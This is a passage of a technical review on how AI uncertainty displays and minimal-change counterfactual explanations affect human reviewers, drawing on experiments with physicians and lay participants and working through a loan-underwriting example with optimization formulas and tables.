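The heatmap contained useful information. In a test on 50 patients, the model got 2.1% of pixels wrong in the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest. In four of five obvious AI failures, the heatmap highlighted the area the AI got wrong. Physicians could therefore have used the heatmap to find errors, although these results are not evidence that they did.

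### A vignette study and a simulation

Two other projects provide no evidence of how professionals respond to uncertainty, although they sound as if they tested it. *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a published plan for a randomized study in which physicians would read about an imaginary patient and an AI tool. The study would vary three things, including how certain the AI's output was.

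*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 420 American family doctors and internists. The AI either placed the patient in the 52nd percentile of "compatibility" and advised against treatment, or placed the patient in the 95th percentile and recommended it. The recommendation therefore changed along with the certainty, and a percentile is not a probability. The paper reports no separate effect of certainty.

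The study found that a longer description of the tool, including its training data and AUC, had no significant effect on physicians' confidence or on how much they thought the tool improved care. This description covered the tool's general accuracy rather than its uncertainty about one patient. The study also could not measure whether physicians relied on the tool appropriately, because all the outcomes were self-reported and the case was imaginary, with no correct answer.

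The second project concerns security analysts, who decide which alerts to escalate and which to close. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compares three "interfaces" on a public dataset of network traffic, but no analyst took part. Each interface was a fixed rule. The baseline escalated every alert with a probability of at least 0.5, and the proposed interface used corrected probabilities and a threshold of 0.09. With one of the two models, the baseline missed 23,693 attacks and the proposed interface missed 2,286.

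The 0.09 threshold is sensible if a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed. Using it increased false alarms from 12,959 to 20,396. The proposed interface also had an uncertainty cue that escalated any alert with a corrected probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Those alerts were already above the threshold, so the cue could never change a decision. The simulation therefore shows the value of choosing the right threshold but does not test the value of displaying uncertainty. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan a study with 40 people, 15 of them practitioners.

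### Lay people and confidence scores

The clearer comparisons for a confidence score attached to a whole recommendation come from lay participants. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) summarize the lesson of an influential early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020): uncertainty information can help people judge when to trust an AI, but accuracy improves only if they know enough to make up for the AI's mistakes.

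Subramanian and colleagues then asked 201 online participants to identify plants and animals in 32 photos. Participants first chose from six possible names without help, then saw the AI's ranking of the names and chose again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each name, as a number and a colored bar.

| | Without probabilities | With probabilities | AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
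| All photos | 52% | 57% | 59% |
| Plants | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 59% | 63% | 62% |

The overall gain of five percentage points was statistically significant. Participants' confidence barely changed, at 56% without probabilities and 58% with them, so it was closer to their accuracy when they saw probabilities.

However, anyone who accepted the AI's first choice every time would have scored 59%. The probabilities could have raised accuracy just by leading people to follow the AI more often, without helping them notice its mistakes. The larger gain for plants fits this explanation, since participants said they knew much less about plants than about animals. But participants with more knowledge became less confident when they saw the probabilities, which suggests that some of them took the AI's uncertainty into account.

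*Why not both?* (2025) examined more closely when people follow a model. In its experiment, 112 online workers used eight facts, such as age, education and occupation, to judge whether people earned more than $100,000 a year. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the model's prediction, and answered again. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw the model's probability, a third got the model's success rate for each income group as well, and a fourth got all of this plus explanations. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right 75% of the time and its confidence was high for half of them.

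The probability did affect how people said they used the model. In the second group, self-rated reliance was 19% higher when the model's confidence was high than when it was low. In the other three groups, it hardly differed. People who saw no probability couldn't adjust to it, but surprisingly, those who saw it along with other information didn't adjust either. Adding more information to a screen may therefore weaken the effect of the probability.

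The accuracy results give less support for showing the model's probability. Accuracy improved most when people were unsure and the model's confidence was high, but this happened even in the group that saw no probability. People may be more willing to take advice when they are unsure, and the model's advice was better when its confidence was high. When both the person and the model had high confidence, accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was statistically significant only in the group that saw explanations.

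*Why not both?* also summarizes earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and the model were about equally accurate on their own. People who saw the model's predictions and confidence scores did better than people or the model alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement.

### Lay people and distributions

*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on full distributions. In it, 95 people, mainly students and researchers, estimated monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from an apartment's size and number of bedrooms. They then saw the model's prediction and could revise their estimate. One group saw only the prediction. The other four groups each saw it at the center of a distribution, which was either narrow (standard deviation $80), wide ($250), lopsided, or split into two peaks with almost nothing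 in between.

McGrath and colleagues report that people ended up closer to the model's prediction when they saw any of the distributions. They conclude that showing uncertainty effectively persuades people to agree with a model, whatever the distribution's shape or width. If so, a display meant to encourage caution could make reviewers more likely to agree with the AI.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The five groups had about 19 people each, and the differences between them were not statistically significant by the usual standard, either in how close people's final estimates were to the model's (p = 0.07) or in how far people moved from their first estimates (p = 0.17).

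The model's advice was also right by definition in the main task, because the researchers used its predictions as the "true" rents when they calculated bonuses. Participants therefore could not overrely on it. The researchers drew the distributions by hand, so the widths had no connection with the model's actual errors.

Even outside the experiment, someone with no better information can reasonably move toward the center of a strange-looking distribution. The width should matter to people who have their own knowledge. Suppose a local resident's estimates are typically off by $250, and their errors are unrelated to the model's. The resident should weight each estimate by one over its variance, which gives the model 91% of the weight when its standard deviation is $80, but only 50% when it is $250. The group with the narrow distribution did end up closest to the model, which is the right direction.

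Earlier experiments with lay people had more encouraging results. McGrath and colleagues describe a game by Roulston and colleagues in which players decided when to salt roads before possible snow. Players who saw error bars around the forecast could make larger profits, although adding explicit probabilities didn't help further. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people deciding when to leave for a bus were most consistent when they saw quantile dot plots. Both tasks have known payoffs and quick outcomes, and the uncertainty is about the outcome itself. An underwriter who sees an interval of 0.31 to 0.60 around a probability of default has none of these advantages.

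### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because researchers define success differently. The heatmap raised trust, and the rent distributions may have raised agreement, but trust and agreement can both rise without decisions improving. It is harder to explain why accuracy improves in some experiments and not in others.

An invented example shows what a confidence score can and can't do. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions. It reports 95% confidence on half of them and 55% on the other half. If the scores are accurate, a reviewer who always accepts its answers will be right 75% of the time. A more selective reviewer accepts the answers at 95% and uses their own judgment for the rest. Whether this helps depends on the reviewer and on the scores:

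| Situation | Accept every answer | Use own judgment when the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are accurate, and the reviewer is right on 65% of the cases where the AI is unsure | 75% | 80% |
| Scores are accurate, but the reviewer is right on only 50% of those cases | 75% | 72.5% |
| Scores are unrelated to the AI's errors, and the reviewer is right on 65% of the cases marked unsure | 75% | 70% |

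The selective reviewer behaves the same way in all three rows. The score improves the results only in the first row, because there the reviewer is better than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure.

The emergency physicians may have been closer to the second row. For patients whose intervals included 5%, the physicians' AUC before they saw the model's estimates was 0.567, no better than the model's 0.616. Both found these patients hard to assess, at least from the record. A physician at the bedside could notice something the record leaves out, just as an underwriter may know about an applicant's savings. Such reviewers have more to gain from knowing when a model's estimate is uncertain. Experiments that give people and the model identical information may be of little use to them, because that design removes the main reason for having an expert.

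The third row shows why researchers should check an uncertainty measure before testing it on people. The spinal heatmap passed this check, but the rent distributions couldn't have because they were drawn by hand.

The width of an interval around a probability also isn't meant to indicate how likely the prediction is to be wrong. Even if the interval around the applicant's 0.45 is narrow, the outcome is still close to a coin toss. A confidence score of 55% shows that doubt. So good results with confidence scores are weak evidence that intervals will work, and poor results with intervals are weak evidence against confidence scores.

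When people see the AI's answer could matter too. The emergency physicians, and the lay participants who identified photos, estimated rents or predicted incomes, all answered before seeing it. This lets people form an independent view, but it may also make them cling to their first answer, as Schoeffer and colleagues warned. Subramanian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between participants' confidence before and after seeing the AI's suggestions, and they interpret this as a sign of such clinging. But some people are more confident than others, and that alone would produce a high correlation.

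None of these experiments compared people who answered first with people who saw the AI's recommendation straight away, so the size of the effect of answering first is unknown. This matters for the lender because its underwriters see the word "refuse" as soon as they open the file.

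## How is a minimal-change counterfactual found and shown?

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant whom the system would have approved. This indirectly gives the underwriter a reason for the refusal, which a confidence score or interval does not. The usual way of finding a counterfactual comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). They define a counterfactual as a statement that the output would have changed if certain inputs had been different and the rest had stayed the same. Many such statements are true of any one case, so they look for the one with the smallest change to the inputs.

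### The optimization problem

Training a model means adjusting its coefficients until its outputs fit the data. The search for a counterfactual keeps the coefficients fixed and adjusts the inputs instead. Wachter and colleagues write the problem as

min over x′, max over λ, of: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original case, here a debt ratio of 0.45 and 2 years in the job.
- x′ is the changed case that the search is looking for.
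- f(x′) is the model's output for the changed case.
- y′ is the desired output, here a probability of 0.30.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two cases, a measure of how much has changed.
- λ is the weight on missing the desired output.

If λ is small, the search returns a counterfactual that is closer to the original case but misses the target. Suppose each extra year in the job counts as a distance of 0.5. With λ = 10, the best solution is to change nothing and leave the probability at 0.45. With λ = 100, the best solution is 3.1 years in the job, which gives a probability of 0.32. With λ = 1,000, it is 3.27 years, which gives 0.302. In practice, the software solves the problem with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to the target.

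A score that is only close to the target can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. At 0.302, for example, the system still recommends refusal. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give several women a diabetes risk score of 0.5, but the changes they published gave scores of 0.51. A developer can aim slightly past the threshold or make the target a strict condition. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the second method, choosing the closest case among only those that get the desired decision.

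The loan model is simple enough to solve by hand. A probability of 0.30 corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, so the applicant's log-odds of −0.2 must fall by 0.647. Each year in the job lowers them by 0.5. Another 1.3 years would therefore be enough, for a total of 3.3. Alternatively, the debt ratio could fall by 0.647/4 = 0.16, to 0.29. (The exact figure is 0.288. At 0.29 the probability is still 0.3015, so a screen with two decimals should show 0.28.)

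### Which change is smaller?

In raw units, the debt change (0.16) is much smaller than the job change (1.3), but that depends on how the lender records its data. If the lender stored debt as a percentage of income, the debt change would be 16 and the job change would be smaller.

To avoid this, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate the MAD, take the median of the input across the dataset, find how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances. The total distance is then

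d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the inputs. Suppose the MAD is 0.10 for the debt ratio and 2 years for time in the job. The debt change has a distance of 0.162/0.10 = 1.62, and the job change has a distance of 1.29/2 = 0.65. The job change is now the minimal one.

Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most inputs unchanged. For the applicant, changing job length always lowers the log-odds more than changing the debt ratio by the same scaled amount, so the best solution changes only job length. If the formula squared each scaled change before adding them, two small changes would give a lower total than one large one. The answer would then be a debt ratio of 0.43 and 3.1 years in the job, which is harder to explain than a change in job length alone.

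Wachter and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the distance on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score. They asked what would give each student an average predicted grade. One student with a below-average prediction had a GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3:

| Distance | GPA | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
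| Original student | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The first distance measure led to a counterfactual with an impossible GPA. GPAs have a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change of several GPA points counted as small.

Scaling by MAD is one of several reasonable choices. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) measures changes in percentiles of the population. Suppose 20% of applicants have debt ratios between 0.29 and 0.45, and 25% have been in their jobs for 2 to 3.3 years. The debt change then moves the applicant past fewer people, so it becomes the minimal one again. Another measure in the paper counts a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income as a larger change than a move from the 50th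 to the 55th, on the assumption that it is harder to achieve.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists many other distance measures and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), some methods minimize the number of inputs that change, while others allow more inputs to change as long as the total distance is small. So when an underwriter reads that 3.3 years in the job is "the smallest change", that result depends on how a developer chose to measure change, perhaps by leaving a software setting at its default.

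### Requirements beyond distance

The nearest case on the other side of the threshold may be impossible or unhelpful. The law-school data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search at first returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and keeping the nearer result. Images are harder because pixel changes that people can barely see are often enough to change a classifier's output. Such changes are tiny by most measures of distance, but they don't help a radiologist understand the output.

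Developers therefore add further requirements. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define ten desirable properties, including these three:

- Sparsity: the counterfactual changes few inputs.
- Plausibility: the changed case resembles cases that occur in the data. A 22-year-old with 15 years in the same job would fail this test.
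- Actionability: the change is possible in real life. Some inputs, such as ethnicity, must stay fixed, and others, such as age, can only go up.

These rules can be specific. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) explained house price predictions with counterfactuals that kept each house's zip code, energy rating and monument status fixed. They also required at least one bathroom, at least 30 square meters of living space and a construction year no later than 2024.

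A fourth common requirement is to offer several different counterfactuals. Ustun and colleagues find the smallest change, rule out that combination of inputs, and search again. This produced five alternatives for one person rejected by a credit model. The person would have been accepted if their most recent payment had been $790 instead of nothing, or if they had had a zero balance in four of the past six months instead of one. A payment of $515 and two months with a zero balance would also have been enough.

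The requirements conflict with each other. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found none that was best on every criterion. The methods that produced the closest counterfactuals sometimes put them in regions with little data, and other methods did better at changing few inputs. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) found the closest possible counterfactuals on ten datasets and checked them with an isolation forest, a model that flags unusual cases. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 96% passed. Making the check a condition of the search raised this to 100%, but the search took longer.

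### Search methods for different models

The best search method depends mainly on the type of model. For linear models, including logistic regression, Ustun and colleagues use integer programming. They list the permitted values of each input and assign a penalty for moving to each one, and a solver finds the combination with the lowest total penalty that changes the decision. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second. It can also prove that no permitted change would work. When a search without this guarantee finds nothing, it may have missed a change that works.

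Neural networks are usually differentiable, so software can calculate how the output responds to a slight change in each input. Gradient search uses this to move the inputs step by step in the direction that reduces the objective fastest. It can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points, keep the best result, and suggest showing the others as alternatives.

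Gradient search doesn't work directly on tree ensembles, such as random forests, because their output changes in steps and is flat in between. But these steps make an exact search possible. If the trees split the debt ratio only at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, every ratio between 0.30 and 0.40 gives the same output, so the search has only four ranges to consider. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) formulates the search as a mixed-integer program, which combines whole-number and continuous variables. Khouna and colleagues use constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out ranges that can't be part of a solution. For soft-voting random forests of 100 trees, where each tree contributes class scores instead of a single vote, their method took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds per case, depending on the dataset. With the plausibility condition, it took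 9 to 43 seconds. They report that faster approximate methods sometimes recommend changes more than ten times larger than necessary.

Developers who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs often use evolutionary search. It starts with a set of candidate cases, keeps those that score best, and creates new candidates by combining and altering them. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, describe it as the most popular method for inputs that are categories, such as occupation. Evolutionary search doesn't guarantee the smallest change.

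Asking a language model for a counterfactual to its own decision is easier but less reliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models asked to make the smallest possible change often changed too little to alter their decision. OpenAI's o3 came closer than Llama 3.3 70B.

The smallest change is easy to compute for a single linear model or decision tree. But Artelt and colleagues proved that, for neural networks and tree ensembles with yes-or-no inputs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The results of Khouna and colleagues don't contradict this, because the proof concerns the worst case and their ensembles were of moderate size. A vendor that describes its counterfactuals as "minimal" should still state whether its software proved that no smaller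 change exists or just stopped searching.

### The model and the world

The loan counterfactual describes the formula's output, which is a probability of default just under 0.30 for someone with a debt ratio of 0.45 and 3.3 years in the job. This applicant's actual risk may not fall to 0.30 after another 16 months in the same job. Perhaps people who stay in their jobs are more careful with money, in which case waiting would change the applicant's data but not their habits. The formula's estimate for the changed applicant is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.46 based on the covariance matrix from earlier.

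The standard method also ignores any effect the inputs may have on each other. Suppose the applicant lowers the debt ratio to 0.28 by taking a better-paid job. Time in the job then resets to zero, so z = −1.0 + 1.12 − 0 = 0.12, and the predicted probability is 0.53. Following the explanation in this way would therefore raise the applicant's predicted risk.

A causal model could account for such links, but Artelt and colleagues point out that these models are often unknown in practice, so researchers have to estimate them from data or build them with experts. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out to show how much a simpler method could do, although they accept that causal counterfactuals might help an expert such as a doctor choosing a treatment.

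Counterfactuals also give an incomplete picture of the model. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, so the model's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network made the predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving an input unchanged is not evidence that the input was irrelevant. Likewise, the 3.3 years doesn't show that the system refused the applicant because of job length rather than debt, since either change would have been enough.

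### What applicants and reviewers need to know

Most research on counterfactuals focuses on recourse, which means telling applicants what to change to get approved next time. Recourse requires holding inputs such as age fixed, because applicants can't make themselves younger. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) point out in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* that even a realistic counterfactual may not be enough, because it describes a goal and not how to reach it. In their example, a customer who earns $30,000 is told they would need to earn more than $42,000, but not how to increase their income.

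The underwriter instead wants to know which input the recommendation depends on and whether that input is correct. Suppose the applicant has worked for the same employer for five years but changed departments two years ago, and the lender's form recorded only the current position. A counterfactual about job length would give the underwriter a reason to check the recorded figure. With the correct figure, the predicted probability is 0.15, and the system recommends approval.

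Holding inputs fixed can be harmful when a counterfactual is meant for an expert reviewing a recommendation. Ustun and colleagues examined credit models in which some people had no way to get approved, and traced this to an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. A counterfactual written for applicants would leave this input out because they can't change it, but the record can be wrong, and an underwriter would want to know if the recommendation depended on it.

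The reviewer also needs a different distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest that people could use counterfactuals for "a guided audit of the data", and they justify adding up absolute changes partly as a model of independent errors. To find errors, though, it makes more sense to divide each change by the typical size of an error than by the typical difference between applicants. Suppose the lender confirms job lengths with employers and is usually within 0.1 years, while its debt ratios are usually off by 0.05. The job change is 13 times the typical error, but the debt change is only about 3 times. The underwriter should therefore check the debt first, although scaling by MAD pointed to the job.

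### Four ways to show a counterfactual

The simplest way to show a counterfactual is in one sentence, such as "If the applicant had been in the job for 3.3 years instead of 2, with the same debt ratio, the system would have recommended approval." Without the phrase about the debt ratio, a reader may assume that 3.3 years is enough for anyone. A single sentence is short and easy to store, but it leaves out the other changes that would have worked.

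A table can show several alternatives. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, put a dash wherever an input stays the same, so that the changes stand out. They use these tables to explain a model's confidence score, but the format works equally well for a decision:

| | Original | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 | Alternative 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
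| Debt ratio | 0.45 | – | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3.3 | – | 2.9 |
| Predicted probability | 0.450 | 0.299 | 0.293 | 0.299 |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Distance (in MADs) | – | 0.65 | 1.70 | 0.95 |

The last row shows the underwriter how the software ranked the alternatives. Ustun and colleagues warn that such tables usually leave out some model inputs. If one of those inputs also changes, a person who makes the listed changes may still be refused.

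A curve shows how the prediction changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. With a debt ratio of 0.45, the applicant's predicted probability would start at 0.69 for a new job, fall to 0.45 at 2 years, cross the 0.30 threshold at 3.3 years and reach 0.15 at 5 years. The underwriter can find the counterfactual where the curve crosses the threshold and see how much a small error in job length would change the prediction. Singh and colleagues used similar plots to find the income at which their loan model's decision changed. As Le and colleagues note, a two-dimensional plot can vary only one input, so it can't show Alternative 3.

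The fourth form replaces the single case with a region of cases that all get the desired decision. Maragno and colleagues developed it because a minimal counterfactual lies right next to the threshold, where a slight deviation can reverse the decision. If the applicant reached 3.3 years in the job but the debt ratio had risen to 0.47, the predicted probability would be 0.32 and the system would still recommend refusal.

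Their method looks for the nearest case that keeps the desired decision even after any deviation up to a chosen size. It works in a loop:

1. Find the nearest case that gets the desired decision.
2. Search the area around it for the deviation that does most to reverse the decision.
3. If that deviation reverses the decision, add the condition that the next solution must withstand it, and return to step 1. If it doesn't, stop.

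A box-shaped region gives a range for each input, so it is also called an interval counterfactual. Maragno and colleagues give the example of a salary "anywhere between 50,000$ and 54,200$". For the loan applicant, a box that allows deviations of 0.02 in the debt ratio and half a year in the job would cover debt ratios from 0.43 to 0.47 and 3.5 to 4.5 years in the job. Every combination in the box leads to approval. This extra safety requires a larger change, 1.0 MAD instead of 0.65, because the center of the box is at 4 years.

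These ranges are easy to misunderstand. The range for time in the job ends at 4.5 years only because the developer chose the size of the box, and the model would also approve someone with ten years in the job and the same debt. The range also looks like an uncertainty interval, although it doesn't measure statistical uncertainty. A screen that shows "0.31 to 0.60" for the probability and "3.5 to 4.5 years" for the job should therefore label the first as a range for the estimate and the second as a set of values that would all lead to approval.

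## Can a counterfactual show why the model is uncertain?

The underwriter sees an interval of 0.31 to 0.60 around the applicant's probability of default and a counterfactual of 3.3 years in the job. Neither shows why the model is uncertain about this applicant, or whether a model trained on slightly different loans would approve someone with 3.3 years in the job. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by combining the two displays. Some search for a change that would make the model more or less certain, while others put an interval around the counterfactual.

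### Changing the confidence score but not the recommendation

Le and colleagues designed their counterfactuals for people who doubt a confidence score. Someone might ask, for example, why a model is 70% confident that an employee will resign, and not 40% or less. The user chooses a target score T, and the software solves

min over x′ of: d(x, x′) + |U(x′) − T|

Here U is the confidence score, and d adds up the changes to the inputs after dividing each by its MAD. The solution must meet two conditions:

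- U(x′) is below T if the original score is above T, and above T if the original score is below it.
- The predicted class stays the same, so the probabilities for x and x′ are on the same side of the decision threshold.

In one example, a model predicts that a 63-year-old who works 12 hours a week in a service job earns less than $50,000. Its confidence score is 57.8%, and the target is 45%. Changing the occupation to manager lowers the score to 30.1%, and changing it to a skilled specialty lowers it to 42.1%. The model still predicts an income below $50,000 in both cases.

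These scores measure the gap between the probabilities of the two classes and are not themselves probabilities. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, gives the formula as U = |2P − 1|. A score of 57.8% therefore means that the model gives a 78.9% probability to an income below $50,000, and a score of 30.1% means 65.1%. Someone who reads "57.8% confident" could easily think that the model's estimated chance of being wrong is 42%.

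The formula can also give misleading scores when the threshold isn't 0.5. Suppose a lender's threshold is 0.30. The loan applicant's 0.45 probability of default gives a score of 0.10. If the underwriter asks why the model isn't at least 30% confident in refusing, the smallest change that raises the score enough and keeps the recommendation the same is about 2.9 years in the job. The probability of default falls to 0.34, but the score rises to 0.31, which implies that the model would be more confident in refusing a safer borrower. This lender would need a score that measures distance from 0.30.

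### What 180 lay participants learned

Le and colleagues tested their explanations on 180 online workers, 90 for the income model and 90 for a model that predicts whether employees will resign. In each group, a third saw no explanation, a third saw a table of alternatives, and a third saw a chart of how the score changes with one input. Everyone answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero.

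| Hypothesis | Income | Resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Tables improve understanding and trust, compared with no explanation | Supported | Supported |
| Charts improve understanding and trust, compared with no explanation | Supported | Supported |
| Charts improve understanding more than tables | Failed | Failed |
| Charts improve trust more than tables | Supported | Failed |
| Charts are more satisfying than tables | Supported | Failed |

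People who were given an explanation unsurprisingly understood more than people who weren't. Those without one saw only the inputs and the predicted class, so they had to guess what affected the score, while the others could often read the answer from the table or chart.

The advantage of charts in the income experiment is also doubtful. Le and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both trust and satisfaction, with effect sizes of 0.26 and 0.28. The difference in understanding was nearly as large (0.23) but had a p-value of 0.13. Perhaps the analysis counted each questionnaire item as a separate observation, which would overstate the evidence.

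The participants' written reasons are more useful to designers. When the resignation model's tables used numbers for categories, such as job levels, many people assumed the score rose or fell steadily with the number. That assumption accounted for 39 of 41 wrong answers about categories from people who saw tables, and 21 of 27 from people who saw charts. Other participants picked whichever case looked most like the example. One had seen that a daily pay rate of 400 gave the highest confidence that an employee would leave, and chose 247 over 200 and 201 because it was closest to 400, but lower pay actually meant higher confidence. An underwriter could misuse a table of alternatives in the same way, by matching a new applicant to the nearest column.

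### Searching for a similar case that the model is sure about

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make a model certain. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), doesn't need a target score. They designed it mainly for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights.

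To keep the changes realistic, CLUE uses a second model, a variational autoencoder. This model learns to compress each case into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and to rebuild the case from the code. If g(c) is the case rebuilt from code c, CLUE solves

min over c of: H(g(c)) + d(g(c), x)

where H is the first model's uncertainty about the rebuilt case and d is the distance from the original case x. For classification, H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The search has four steps:

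1. Compress the original case into its latent code.
2. Rebuild a case from the code, then calculate its uncertainty and its distance from the original.
3. Adjust the code in the direction that reduces the sum of the two fastest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sum stops falling, for at most 35 rounds, and show how the rebuilt case differs from the original.

Searching among codes instead of raw inputs matters most for images. Antorán and colleagues show an example with an ambiguous handwritten digit. Searching the raw inputs directly turned the digit into noise that the model was certain about, while CLUE, which searches among codes, corrected the lower part of the digit.

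In a test of CLUE, machine-learning graduate students saw one case about which the model was uncertain and a similar one about which it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The test compared four ways of producing the certain case, with ten students for each. Students were right 82.2% of the time when CLUE supplied that case, 62.2% when other people chose it, 61.7% when it was random, and 52.8% when it came from a single step in the direction that reduced uncertainty fastest.

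That large advantage is in predicting the model's uncertainty, not in making decisions. A pair of cases can also leave the cause of the uncertainty unclear. In one sample question about criminal defendants, the two cases differed in race, previous reoffending and number of prior convictions, so the reader couldn't tell which difference mattered.

The autoencoder can also make the explanation misleading. When Antorán and colleagues used one with too little capacity, compressing and rebuilding an uncertain digit was enough to make the model much more certain about it. The explanation then highlighted details that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty. A developer can check for this by measuring the model's uncertainty about the rebuilt case before the search begins.

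A single case can have several such explanations. *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set within a chosen distance of the original code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends this to groups of cases and suggests that domain experts could use the results to focus on the inputs that the model finds anomalous. It also argues that a system should explain its uncertainty before its prediction. Antorán and colleagues recommend explaining the uncertainty instead of the prediction when a model is unsure, because chance differences in training can strongly affect an explanation of an uncertain prediction. But an underwriter still has to approve or refuse an applicant when the model is unsure, and needs to know what the recommendation depends on.

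### Two reasons for a probability near one half

Entropy mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which call for different responses. Sokol and colleagues separate them using an ensemble, a collection of models trained for the same task. The entropy of the models' average probability measures total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies measures the aleatoric part, and subtracting this from the total gives the epistemic part.

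Suppose every model in an ensemble gives one borrower a 0.50 probability of default. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For a second borrower, half the models give 0.10 and the other half give 0.90. The average is still 0.50 and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 are epistemic. More data on similar loans would reduce the uncertainty for the second borrower but not the first.

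The applicant at 0.45 is much closer to the first borrower. With a standard error of 0.3, the total entropy is about 0.99 bits, of which only about 0.02 is epistemic. A search for lower entropy would therefore lead to someone with much more or much less debt, whose outcome is easier to predict. That comparison reveals little about the applicant. The most useful explanation might be that the model has no data on savings, but a counterfactual can change only the inputs the model has, so it can't show that one is missing.

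Such a search can find more when the uncertainty is epistemic. The applicant with a debt ratio of 0.20 and a new job also has a probability of 0.45, but with a standard error of 0.37. Raising the debt ratio to 0.45 would reduce the standard error to 0.33, even though the applicant would be riskier. The underwriter could reasonably infer that the lender has less experience with new employees who have little debt.

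### An interval for each alternative

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, put an interval around every alternative they show. Their method works with any model that produces a score, and uses Venn-Abers prediction to correct the score and supply the interval:

1. Set aside some past cases for calibration, and calculate the corrected probability and interval for the new case.
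2. For an input with categories, such as occupation, substitute each of the other categories in turn and recalculate both.
3. For a numerical input, choose a threshold close to the case's value and divide the calibration cases into those above it and those below it.
4. Find the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the input within each group. Substitute each of these values into the new case, recalculate, and average the results for the group.
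5. Show each alternative as a rule with its own probability and interval.

The method can also calculate a weight for each input by subtracting the average probability for the changed cases from the original probability. Löfström and colleagues call this a factual explanation.

The rules look like smallest-change counterfactuals but mean something different. Suppose the threshold for the loan applicant is 3 years in the job, and the percentiles among borrowers above it are 4, 6 and 10 years. Ignoring the Venn-Abers correction, the model gives these values probabilities of 0.23, 0.10 and 0.01, so the rule reads "more than 3 years in the job: 0.12". At 3.1 years, the probability is 0.32 and the system still recommends refusal, although an underwriter would naturally conclude from the rule that 3.1 years is enough.

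As with other Venn-Abers intervals, the width reflects how many calibration cases have similar scores, so the interval can be narrow even if no calibration case resembles the changed applicant.

Löfström and colleagues later published a faster version that cut the average time per explanation from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds, but it can't produce alternative rules. For a loan review, those rules are worth the extra fifth of a second.

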